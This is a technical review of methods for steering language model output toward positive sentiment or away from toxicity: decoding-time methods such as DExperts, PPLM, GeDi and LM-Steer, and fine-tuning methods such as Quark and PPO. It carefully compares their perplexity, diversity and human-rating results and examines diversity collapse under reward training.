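Here *z* stands for the original model's logits, *z⁺* for the expert's and *z⁻* for the anti-expert's, and α is the steering strength. In the softmax, each combined logit becomes e^z × (e^(z⁺) / e^(z⁻))^α. Within any one model, *e* to the power of a token's logit is the token's probability times a constant that is the same for all tokens. These constants drop out when softmax rescales the results to sum to 1, which leaves

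P′(token) ∝ P(token) × (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

The method multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that depends on how much more likely the token is in positive reviews than in negative ones.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather was" and only two words can follow. The original model gives "awful" a probability of 0.8 and "lovely" 0.2. The expert gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and the anti-expert 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 0.5 for "awful" and 3 for "lovely". With α = 1, each word's original probability is multiplied by its ratio, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "awful" and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for "lovely". These sum to 1, so they are the new probabilities, and "lovely" is now the more likely word. Raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of "lovely" by 6. With α = 3.2, the value Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, the probability of "lovely" is 0.987.

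### Why DExperts discards unlikely tokens first

Raising a ratio to the power of 3.2 is risky when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. For example, the original model might give a probability of 0.00001 to a third word that makes no sense after "The weather was". If the expert gives that word 0.001 and the anti-expert gives it 0.00001, the ratio is 100, and 100 to the power of 3.2 is about 2.5 million. The word's product is then 25, compared with 6.7 for "lovely" and 0.09 for "awful", so the program would pick the nonsensical word 79 percent of the time. A large ratio between two tiny probabilities is enough to cause this, and models estimate tiny probabilities least accurately.

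DExperts avoids this by cutting the list of candidates before it applies the correction. It keeps only the original model's nucleus, with a threshold of 0.9, and sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so their probability is zero whatever the ratio. In the example, "awful" and "lovely" stay and the third word is removed. If the program took the nucleus after applying the correction, the nonsensical word would be at the top of the list and would be kept.

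This order of steps guarantees that each token was plausible under the original model at that point in the text. It also limits how much the method can remove, because if every candidate in the nucleus is gloomy, DExperts can only choose the least gloomy one. Liu and colleagues justify the step by analogy with ordinary sampling and did not test the method without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their test on GPT-3 Ada, whose interface showed only the 100 most likely tokens, provides some indirect support. Even with this restricted choice, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent.

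### Classifiers, control codes and further pretraining

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), published two years before DExperts, used a classifier to change the next-token probabilities indirectly. Its method, PPLM, alters the keys and values, the activations that the model stores for earlier tokens and uses to predict the next one. At each step, the classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute. PPLM calculates which small changes to the keys and values would raise that estimate, makes those changes, and repeats this 3 to 10 times before computing new logits.

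Without constraints, this quickly produces unrealistic text that only scores well on the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues added a KL penalty, which grows as the changed next-token probabilities move away from the original ones. They also sampled from a weighted geometric mean of the changed and original probabilities, which keeps the result closer to the original model. This averaging is a weaker protection than removing tokens from the list, because with a typical weight of 0.9 on the changed model, a token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5 still gets 0.27 before rescaling.

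*GeDi* (2020) uses a language model as the classifier. This model predicts text for a given label, such as "positive" or "negative", and is trained with both an ordinary language modelling loss and a loss for telling the labels apart. Bayes' rule converts its predictions into the probability that the text would be positive if it continued with a particular token. GeDi raises this probability to a power and reweights the original model's token probabilities by the result. Liu and colleagues kept the recommended power of 30, which gives a token with a 0.9 probability of being positive about 34 times the weight of a token with a probability of 0.8.

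The benchmark also includes two alternatives that rely on training. CTRL is a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text labelled with control codes. To get positive text, Liu and colleagues put the code for reviews and a rating of 5.0 before the prompt. For domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), they used a classifier to select the most positive 2 percent of OpenWebText and continued training GPT-2 on those documents. The documents come from the same source as the prompts, unlike the film reviews used to train DExperts.

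### LM-Steer

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, found a way to steer without running a second model. GPT-2 computes a token's logit from two lists of numbers. The context vector *c* summarises the text so far, and the output embedding *e* is a fixed list for each token in the vocabulary. The logit is their dot product, which means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. LM-Steer replaces every output embedding with

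e′ = (I + εW)e

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, *W* is a learned square matrix and ε is the steering strength. The new logit is

cᵀe′ = cᵀe + ε cᵀWe

so the method adds a correction to the original logit, and the size of the correction depends on both the token and the context.

A two-dimensional example shows what this adds. The first number of each word's embedding tracks whether the word is a description, and the second tracks whether it is positive, so "lovely" is (1, 1) and "awful" is (1, −1). After "The weather was", the context vector might be (2, −0.5), because a description fits next and the tone is slightly gloomy. The logits are 1.5 for "lovely" and 2.5 for "awful", so "awful" is more likely, at 73 percent. If *W* has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the correction is ε times the context's first number times the word's second number.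 With ε = 0.5, it adds 1 to the logit for "lovely" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "awful", so the two words swap probabilities. The same matrix changes nothing when the context's first number is 0, which means that no description is expected.

A fixed bonus for positive words could not do this, because it would raise the score of "lovely" by the same amount in every context. Han and colleagues tested a fixed bonus or penalty for each word and got worse results on sentiment. With negative prompts, it made 26 percent of continuations positive, compared with 41 percent for LM-Steer, and its perplexity was 99, compared with 41 for LM-Steer. On toxicity, the fixed version removed less toxicity than LM-Steer but had a lower perplexity, 18.28 compared with 28.26. Toxicity may depend more on particular words than sentiment does, which would make a simple list more useful.

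Han and colleagues trained *W* on film reviews from SST-5 while keeping GPT-2 frozen. They adjusted *W* to make the positive reviews as likely as possible with ε at 0.001 and the negative reviews as likely as possible with ε at −0.001. The same matrix can therefore steer toward either sentiment, depending on the sign of ε. They trained a second matrix alongside it to absorb what all the reviews have in common, such as talk about films, so that *W* would mainly capture sentiment. During generation, they set ε to five times its training value. For GPT-2 Large, *W* is a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix with about 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2 percent of the model's size.

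### What steering towards positive text cost

The table shows the results for steering towards positive sentiment. The success rate is the share of continuations of negative prompts that the classifier labelled positive. Perplexity and dist-n are not broken down by type of prompt.

| Method | Success on negative prompts (%) | Perplexity | Ratio to GPT-2 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
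| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.00 | 29.28 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DAPT | 14.17 | 30.52 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| LM-Steer (large) | 41.23 | 41.20 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CTRL | 18.88 | 43.79 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DExperts (large) | 36.42 | 45.83 | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 4.43 | 46.00 | 1.57 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GeDi | 26.80 | 58.41 | 1.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Positive expert on its own | 43.80 | 64.32 | 2.20 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
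| PPLM | 8.72 | 142.11 | 4.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The LM-Steer row comes from Han and colleagues, who copied most of the other rows from Liu and colleagues. Han and colleagues report using GPT-2 Large to score perplexity, but the copied figures come from GPT-2 XL. LM-Steer's ratio of 1.41 may therefore be inaccurate, and its perplexity lead over DExperts is too small to be meaningful. The results table in *Quark* also does not fully match this one.

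Perplexity rose with every method, while dist-2 and dist-3 barely changed for most of them. DExperts raised perplexity by 57 percent and lowered both diversity scores by 0.01. PPLM's perplexity was almost five times GPT-2's, yet its diversity scores rose slightly because broken text also contains unusual word sequences. LM-Steer is a partial exception because its dist-1 was 0.46, compared with 0.58 for GPT-2, so it used about a fifth fewer different words in the same amount of text.

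DAPT affected perplexity the least, and only slightly, but it also made only 14 percent of the continuations of negative prompts positive. On neutral prompts it made 77 percent positive, compared with 94 percent for DExperts. A developer who only needs most continuations of neutral prompts to be positive might reasonably choose DAPT. Methods with higher perplexity did not reliably give more control. PPLM had by far the highest perplexity and one of the lowest success rates. Liu and colleagues attributed its high average to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity, so many of its texts may have been fine. They also tuned PPLM's settings for toxicity, and PPLM was too slow for them to repeat the search for sentiment. It took 25 seconds per continuation, compared with a third of a second for DExperts.

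Part of the rise in perplexity is unavoidable when a method does what the benchmark requires. In the weather example, a scoring model with the same probabilities as the original GPT-2 gives the unsteered choices an average perplexity of 1.65. With DExperts at α = 3.2, the program almost always picks "lovely", which has a probability of only 0.2 under the scoring model. The perplexity roughly triples to 4.9, although "The weather was lovely" is a good sentence. The negative prompts are an extreme case, since GPT-2 had never continued them positively.

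Other parts of the increase reflect real side effects. Generating directly from the positive expert gave the highest success rate on negative prompts, but Liu and colleagues observed that it steered almost every text towards films. DExperts largely avoids this because the anti-expert was also trained on film reviews. If "film" is equally likely in positive and negative reviews, its ratio is 1 and the correction does not change it.

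This also explains what goes wrong when a developer has examples of only the unwanted attribute. Liu and colleagues tested a version of DExperts that keeps the anti-expert but replaces the expert with the original model. Suppose "film" has a probability of 0.01 in the original model and 0.05 in the anti-expert. With α = 2, the value they used, "film" becomes 25 times less likely relative to words on which the two models agree, although it isn't a negative word. The steering therefore moves the text away from film reviews in general, and only partly away from negativity.

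Using only an anti-expert worked poorly for sentiment. Perplexity was as high as with the full method, dist-3 fell to 0.78, and the success rate on negative prompts was hardly higher than selection alone might produce. The anti-expert alone worked much better for toxicity, where the text needs no opposite quality. It cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52 to 19 percent. The full method cut that share further, to 13 percent, with a perplexity of 32.41, compared with 52.02 for the anti-expert alone and 25.45 for GPT-2. Its dist-3 was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the anti-expert alone. Harmless examples from the same kind of source as the toxic ones therefore protected both fluency and diversity.

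### Steering strength

Sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly when Liu and colleagues varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. They chose ±3.2 because beyond about that point, sentiment shifted less for each further loss of fluency. The scores in the table therefore come from near the strong end of the range, and a developer who wants a slightly friendlier chatbot would lose less fluency.

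When Han and colleagues varied ε in their toxicity experiment, most of the reduction in toxicity came with a small increase in perplexity. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.004 lowered the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.56 to 0.23 and raised perplexity by 5 percent. Doubling ε to 0.008 lowered the probability to 0.12 and raised perplexity by another 23 percent. Over the whole range, dist-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.80.

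Their examples also show that stronger steering can make text repetitive and change its subject, which these averages can hide. None of the outputs starting from "What" is toxic. The unsteered model wrote about improving a car engine's performance. At three times the training strength, the steered model wrote "What's on your mind?" twice in a row, and at five times, it produced a rambling passage about what people watch on Netflix.

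The direction of steering also matters. DExperts made 64 percent of continuations negative when the prompts were positive, but only 36 percent positive when the prompts were negative, at practically the same perplexity. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse. If so, results for steering in one direction are a poor guide to how much steering in the other harms the text.

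### What human raters thought

Human raters judged DExperts more favorably than its perplexity would suggest. Liu and colleagues showed them pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from a competitor, and asked which was more positive, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt. On negative prompts, raters preferred DExperts to every competitor tested on all three questions, including unsteered GPT-2, even though DExperts raised perplexity by more than half.

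One published example makes this plausible. Given "Trust in automation can only evolve from", DExperts continued with "awareness and acceptance of the importance of automation to business success". With the sign of α reversed, it wrote "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent". Both continuations read normally, though the positive one sounds promotional.

The ratings are limited evidence because each comparison on negative prompts uses 30 prompts with two pairs each, and the continuations have at most 20 tokens, too few to show whether longer text would stay coherent. Raters also answered all the questions about a pair together, so a preference for cheerful text may have affected their fluency ratings. The toxicity experiment is a useful check because neither text had to be cheerful, and raters there found DExperts and GPT-2 equally fluent. Han and colleagues got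 a similar result when four students compared LM-Steer with GPT-2 on the same task. The students preferred LM-Steer's fluency in 21 percent of cases and GPT-2's in 21.5 percent, and called the rest a tie.

When people noticed damage to the text, its perplexity was usually high too. GeDi steered positive prompts towards negative sentiment almost as well as DExperts, but raters found its text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Its perplexity on this task was 84, compared with 46 for DExperts.

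### Newer tests and methods

Scores on the old benchmark depend heavily on settings. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts and averaged the results of three sentiment classifiers. GeDi produced the requested sentiment 91 percent of the time, as did Llama 2 70B Chat when prompted for it. They report 50.5 percent for DExperts on neutral prompts, compared with the 95.4 percent originally reported. But they list α as 0, which turns the steering off, so this figure describes ordinary GPT-2 and is not evidence against DExperts.

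The mistake provides an unsteered baseline, which shows how unstable the perplexity figures are. In this study, PPLM had a perplexity of 30, less than half the 65 of the switched-off DExperts, whereas on the original benchmark its perplexity was almost five times GPT-2's. This study ran PPLM with a gentler configuration on a smaller GPT-2, generated up to 50 tokens instead of 20, and sampled only from the ten most likely tokens. A perplexity ratio is therefore weak evidence about a method unless both texts come from the same model with the same length and sampling settings.

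To avoid penalising unusual words, Lorandi and Belz measure fluency with SLOR. It takes the text's average log-probability per token and subtracts what one would expect from how common each word is on its own:

SLOR = (ln P(text) − ln P_unigram(text)) / number of tokens

P_unigram is the product of the words' probabilities without any context. Falcon 40B Instruct, another prompted chat model, had a perplexity of 1,911 compared with PPLM's 30, but their SLOR scores were nearly equal, at 12.7 and 12.9. Without the two prompted models, SLOR and perplexity ranked the systems almost identically on sentiment, so the choice of metric matters most when a comparison includes modern chat models.

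Some current methods still cut the candidate list first. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* presents SWAI, which needs no expert models. It counts how often each token occurs in texts with and without the wanted attribute and turns the counts into a score. At each step it takes the original model's 100 most likely tokens, picks the half with the highest scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against the other half by about 4.5. Every favored token gets the same bonus, so no single ratio can become extreme.

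The researchers tested SWAI on base versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, with GPT-4o judging whether the text had the requested property. When rewriting news articles for one of three reading levels, SWAI on Llama 3.1 8B hit the right level 85 percent of the time, with a perplexity of 8.9. DExperts was close to chance at 35 percent and had a perplexity of 13.1. For politeness, SWAI was again more accurate, at 77 percent against 69 percent for DExperts, but its perplexity was higher, at 25.9 against 15.6. The comparison has no results for unsteered text, so it shows which method had the higher perplexity on each task but not how much either method raised it. Three human raters confirmed the reading levels in 63 to 78 percent of cases but did not rate fluency.

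As the bonus increased, SWAI's accuracy on reading level rose from 65 percent at 1.0 to a peak at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. The researchers attribute the decline to less coherent text, which was harder to classify. Limiting the candidates to plausible tokens evidently did not prevent large bonuses from harming the text.

Researchers also still mix an expert with the original model, for instance to make generated code more secure. *CoGate* (2026) identifies a weakness in all these methods: they rely on a ratio or a difference, which shows how much more likely a token is under the expert but not whether the expert's prediction is useful. A ratio of 3 can come from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 or from 0.0006 and 0.0002. *CoGate* therefore makes the expert's influence depend on how confident the expert is.

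*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) describes a 2024 method, Controlled Decoding, that includes the trade-off between control and fluency in its objective. The method maximises a reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The best solution multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with a learned estimate of how well the text will turn out after that token. DExperts has the same form, with the logarithm of its ratio in place of the estimate, but its ratio covers only the next token, while a learned estimate can reflect how the sentence is likely to continue.

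*SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) controls how positive or negative each sentence in a story or review is, and fills in masked words using the text on both sides. This finer control is closer to what many developers want than the old benchmark's two sentiment labels.

Steering away from toxicity with SWAI's word scores makes the model less likely to write about women or address the reader, a side effect that neither perplexity nor dist-n would measure. The tokens most typical of toxic text include obvious insults, but also "you", "her", "she", "black" and "women". Those most typical of non-toxic text include "government", "million", "company" and "officials", so the steering also favors the vocabulary of business news.

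## Fine-tuning on the model's own scored samples

Steering the word probabilities takes extra computation for every token, so a developer may prefer to train the change into the model's weights. Lu and colleagues did this with Quark, a method they published in 2022, and their results show a modest loss of both fluency and diversity. They nevertheless concluded that Quark unlearns toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition "without sacrificing underlying language qualities such as fluency and diversity". The claim that this kind of training can remove negative sentiment without loss comes largely from their paper.

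### How Quark works

Quark needs no collection of well-written cheerful text. It starts from a language model, a set of prompts and a reward function. For sentiment, the reward is a classifier's score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). Training goes through step 1 once and then repeats steps 2 to 4:

1. The original model writes a continuation for each training prompt, and the classifier scores it. The scored texts form a pool.
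2. The program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into five groups of equal size, called quantiles.
3. The model trains on texts from all five quantiles. In front of each prompt stands a reward token, an extra vocabulary item that identifies the quantile.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best quantile's token in front of every prompt. The classifier scores these too, and they join the pool.

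The standard for the best fifth rises during training, because better texts arrive and can push earlier ones into lower quantiles. Lu and colleagues sampled new texts 16 times in 8,000 training steps. Gloomy continuations stay in the pool throughout, and the model learns from them what the token for the lowest quantile means. After training, the developer puts the token for the best fifth in front of every prompt.

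Training maximises the average, over all quantiles, of

ln p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation, *r_k* the reward token, *p₀* the original model and *p_θ* the model in training. The first term rewards the model for predicting the texts in the pool. The second is a KL penalty, added up over every position *t* in the text:

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σ p₀(token) × ln(p₀(token) / p_θ(token))

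Suppose that after "The weather was" the original model gives "awful" a probability of 0.8 and "lovely" 0.2, and training swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is then 0.83. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05, which makes the penalty 0.04. The penalty only weakly resists the change, because each training text that has "lovely" at this point improves the first term by 1.39.

### The contrast with PPO

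The main alternative at the time was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method. It raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected, and a second network, the value model, estimates what to expect. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Don't throw away your value model!*, PPO builds its KL penalty into the reward. Each token costs

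β × ln(p_θ(token) / p₀(token))

and the last token also earns the score for the whole text. Quark does without the value model, and it computes the penalty exactly over the whole vocabulary, while PPO estimates it from the tokens that the model happens to draw.

PPO and Quark also compute their KL penalties in opposite directions. PPO's penalty is reverse KL, KL(p_θ ‖ p₀), when averaged over the model's own samples, while Quark uses forward KL, KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ). If training cuts the probability of "awful" from 0.8 to 0.001, forward KL is 5.0, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Reverse KL is 1.6 and can hardly rise further. If training instead raises the probability of a nonsensical word from 0.00001 to 0.1, forward KL is only 0.11, but reverse KL is 0.83. Forward KL therefore mainly penalizes the loss of words the model used to produce, which should help diversity,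 while reverse KL mainly penalizes implausible words, which should help fluency.

### Results for negative sentiment

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with Quark and with PPO and tested both on the sentiment benchmark from *DEXPERTS*. These are their results for unlearning negative sentiment:

| Model | Positive on negative prompts (%) | Positive on neutral prompts (%) | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
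|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.00 | 50.02 | 11.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 43.13 | 94.10 | 15.16 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 46.55 | 95.00 | 14.54 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Quark raised perplexity by 27 percent, and PPO raised it by 33 percent. Part of this increase is unavoidable for any method that continues negative prompts positively. In full-length continuations, the small drop in dist-2 means about 50 percent more repeated word pairs.

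The success rates may overstate how well both methods work. Deng and Raffel (2023) point out in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that Quark and PPO were trained with the same classifier that later scored them, so the models could have learned its quirks as well as positive sentiment. Human raters confirmed that Quark's text was more positive. In 200 comparisons with GPT-2, each rated by three people, they judged Quark's continuation more positive 58 percent of the time, GPT-2's 4 percent, and the rest a tie. Quark's margin over DExperts was narrower, at 32 to 18 percent.

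The raters also found Quark's text more fluent than GPT-2's, by 36 to 10 percent, although its perplexity was higher. This is the best evidence for the claim of no loss, but as with DExperts, the cheerful tone may have influenced the raters. When Lu and colleagues unlearned positive sentiment instead, perplexity rose by a similar 29 percent, but Quark's lead in fluency was only 28 to 24 percent.

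Liu, Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a search to a PPO-trained model, using the value model to look several tokens ahead. The search raised the share of positive continuations from 52 to 87 percent. Raters preferred the fluency of text produced with the search by 50 to 37 percent when the target was positive text, but preferred plain PPO by 44 to 34 percent when the target was negative text. Perplexity fell slightly in both cases. Raters therefore judged the more cheerful text to be more fluent both times. The fluency ratings would be more convincing if raters had not also been asked about sentiment.

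### Why the published perplexities do not match

The table in *Quark* gives unsteered GPT-2 a perplexity of 11.42, but Liu and colleagues had measured 29.28. Lu and colleagues say they took all results except those for PPO from that earlier paper, and the scores for DAPT (further pretraining on positive web text), GeDi, CTRL and PPLM are the same in both. In the *Quark* table, the advantage over earlier methods appears very large, with perplexities of 30.52 for DAPT and 58.41 for GeDi. DAPT seems to nearly triple GPT-2's perplexity there, whereas Liu and colleagues had found an increase of 4 percent.

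A second discrepancy is that DExperts has a perplexity of 45.83 in the earlier table and 25.83 in the later one. This looks like a typing error, since only one digit differs and the score for steering in the opposite direction, 45.91, is unchanged. But its two diversity scores also rose by 0.01, so DExperts may have been measured again.

The published material does not explain why the two papers report different perplexities for GPT-2. Both list the same model, sampling threshold and scoring model. The code released by Lu, Welleck and colleagues computes perplexity in a separate script, and its instructions do not mention the mismatch. The papers may have averaged perplexity differently. Liu and colleagues computed perplexity for each continuation and took the mean, which a few extreme texts can dominate. Pooling all tokens before computing perplexity gives a lower figure. For example, two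 equally long texts with perplexities of 4 and 100 have a mean of 52 but a pooled perplexity of 20, a gap about as large as the one between the two GPT-2 scores. It is unclear whether Lu and colleagues pooled their tokens.

Later papers have added to the confusion. Deng and Raffel copied both the 11.42 and the 25.83 into their comparison. Liu, Cohen and colleagues trained a replica of the PPO model from *Quark* under slightly different settings and described its performance as similar. They report a perplexity of 3.57, while Lu and colleagues reported 15.16, also with GPT-2 XL as the scoring model. A replica is unlikely to have a perplexity four times lower than the original, so the scale has probably changed again.

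Choices that papers often mention only in passing can affect perplexity as much as Quark does. Deng and Raffel's method, RAD, uses a small reward model to score the most likely next tokens and raises the logits of those with high scores. In their toxicity experiment, increasing the number of candidate tokens from 20 to 50 at the same low steering strength raised perplexity from 12.54 to 16.86 (34 percent), while toxicity barely changed. The model used to measure perplexity has a similar effect. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), the same text from unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 4.13 under a model from its own family and 5.07 under Qwen3-14B, which is 23 percent higher.

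It is therefore safer to divide each method's perplexity by the GPT-2 score from the paper that measured it:

| Method | Ratio for positive sentiment | Ratio for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Quark | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| PPO | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| DExperts | 1.57 | 1.27 |

After the correction, Quark still does well, but its lead is much smaller. In the original toxicity table, DExperts appears to almost triple GPT-2's perplexity, but the corrected increase is 27 percent. DAPT has the lowest ratio for sentiment, but it rarely continued negative prompts with positive text. The ratios are not fully comparable. If one paper averaged over texts and the other pooled tokens, a few broken continuations would inflate only the first paper's ratios.

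### What protects quality during training

Lu and colleagues removed parts of Quark one at a time to see what each contributes to the toxicity results on a validation set. The second column gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25.

| Version of Quark | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| No KL penalty | 3.1 | 13.29 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
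| KL estimated from single tokens | 3.8 | 13.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Training on the best quantile only | 1.4 | 21.92 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Dropping the KL penalty raised perplexity by less than 5 percent and left diversity unchanged. Estimating the penalty from single tokens, as PPO does, gave worse perplexity than using no penalty, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate. Training on only the best quantile did far more damage, raising perplexity by 72 percent. Dist-2 was 0.43, which for full-length continuations means that more than half of all bigrams were repeats.

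Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in the best quantile. Including the lower quantiles probably limits this. They contain many of the original model's own continuations, so the model keeps training on ordinary writing under the other reward tokens, and most of what it learns about grammar there should carry over to the best token. If a model is repeatedly trained on only the highest-scoring of its own samples, its output becomes less varied with each round.

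Two details make this less certain. The version trained on the best quantile also removed more toxicity, so some of its damage may come from a stronger intervention. Lu and colleagues also tested a version trained on the best quantile without reward tokens. Its perplexity was only 14.19, and 14.6 percent of prompts still led to toxic text. With a single quantile, the token never changes and carries no information, so the two versions should behave much alike. The paper does not explain why they differ so much. Lu and colleagues also did not repeat their runs often enough to estimate random variation, so the small effect of the KL penalty could be partly chance.

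Raising the penalty β lowered perplexity but slightly increased toxicity. More frequent sampling reduced toxicity and increased diversity because the model had a larger pool of samples to learn from. Perplexity first fell and then rose as sampling became more frequent.

### Unlearning repetition

Lu and colleagues also used Quark to reduce repetition, which is itself a fault in the writing. They started with the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and had it always choose the most likely next token, which makes loops especially common. The reward was the product of three shares: distinct bigrams, distinct trigrams and distinct four-token sequences in a text. In some runs they added an "unlikelihood" loss, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, in this case repetitions. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5.

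| Training | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Repeated bigrams (%) | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.23 | 69.21 | 1.89 | 2.55 |
| Unlikelihood | 28.57 | 24.12 | 2.90 | 3.19 |
| Quark | 26.22 | 39.89 | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 27.97 | 18.76 | 3.92 | 4.04 |

Combining Quark with unlikelihood training raised perplexity on human text by 15 percent but more than doubled the fluency rating, bringing it close to the 4.01 that raters gave real Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose because real articles repeat names and phrases, and a model trained to avoid repetition predicts them less well. Perplexity alone would have favored the more repetitive model, which generated a passage where an officer is promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 until 1963.

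However, a good fluency rating does not mean that the text makes sense. The raters' instructions defined fluent text as grammatical, easy to read and not repetitive. The combined method produced a biography of the same officer that meets all three criteria, even though he dies in 1953 and marries in 1963.

### Reward fine-tuning and diversity since 2025

Recent work on training with rewards has paid much more attention to diversity, mostly in mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer. Few of these studies remove a tone or style, but they do analyse the same combination of a reward and a KL penalty. With the reverse KL that PPO uses, the best possible model reweights the original probabilities exponentially, as in Controlled Decoding, but for whole texts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the formula:

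p(text) ∝ p₀(text) × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations, a gloomy one with a probability of 0.6 and two cheerful ones with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If the reward is 0 for gloomy text and 1 for cheerful text, and β is 0.1, the gloomy continuation almost disappears. The cheerful ones rise to 0.75 and 0.25, so the first is still three times as likely as the second. In principle, a yes-or-no reward therefore removes the attribute without changing the variety of the remaining text. Sentiment classifiers, however, give graded scores, which do change it. If a classifier scores the two cheerful texts 0.99 and 0.80, the probability of the second falls to about 0.05, even though a developer might like both equally.

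The formula also never reduces a text's probability to exactly zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *SAGE* (2026) starts from the same formula and concludes that training sharpens common outputs and suppresses rare ones. The papers disagree mostly about what counts as collapse, since a text with a probability of one in a million is still possible but almost certainly won't appear in 25 samples. Real training can also fall short of the ideal solution, because a model that rarely writes a certain kind of good text has few chances to earn a reward for it.

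The KL penalty slows the narrowing but does not remove its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the cause to the goal of maximising average reward, which does not reward a model for keeping a second good answer once it has one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity on planning tasks kept falling without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but made the model less accurate on its training tasks. This trade-off may depend on using a fixed penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes a constraint that tightens only when the text gets worse. In dialogue and code generation, models trained with this constraint earned higher rewards and stayed coherent even as they moved far from the original model.

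The direction of the penalty also matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared both directions and found that models trained with reverse KL settled on a single style of solution, while forward KL preserved several. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty also became less likely to find a correct answer when given several attempts. This supports the direction that Lu and colleagues chose, but *The Choice of Divergence* averages the penalty over the original model's outputs, whereas Quark averages it over a pool that increasingly consists of the new model's texts. Quark may therefore do less to preserve kinds of text that the new model no longer writes.

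*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which training stages reduce diversity. It followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training stages on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt, and used embeddings to measure diversity of meaning. The "Think" version first trained on reasoning examples written by two other models, which removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity. Training on pairs of better and worse answers removed another 4 percent, and the final stage, reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, restored 4 percent. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average.

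These results suggest that the source of the training text can matter more than the KL penalty, which fits the small effect of dropping the penalty from Quark. Training a model on its own samples makes some of the text it already produces more likely, whereas training it to imitate two other models shifts its writing toward theirs. The 93 percent is less impressive than it looks, though. In story writing, the models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all their diversity but beat the base model in only about half of the comparisons, so their training had hardly changed how well they write stories. The Think version won more than 97 percent, but its 16 stories were about as varied as 2.6 completely different ones, down from 6.9. In a differently trained version of Olmo 3, however, reinforcement learning itself removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on school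 mathematics problems.

Distinct n-grams would have missed most of this. On the story prompts, the Think version's stories became more similar in meaning even as their wording became more varied. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while expectation-adjusted distinct, which corrects distinct n-grams for length, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The dist-2 and dist-3 scores in *Quark* therefore cannot rule out that its cheerful continuations were all similar in meaning.

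Successful removal causes some loss of variety, because a model that no longer writes gloomy text has fewer kinds of text left. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from any further loss on tasks with checkable answers, by measuring diversity among all outputs and among correct outputs alone. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained among correct outputs, so the correct answers had become more alike. On short programming problems, only 38 percent remained, and the rest came from no longer making varied mistakes. The same check would work for sentiment. About half of GPT-2's continuations of neutral prompts are positive before training, so researchers could compare the variety of those continuations with the variety of positive continuations after training.

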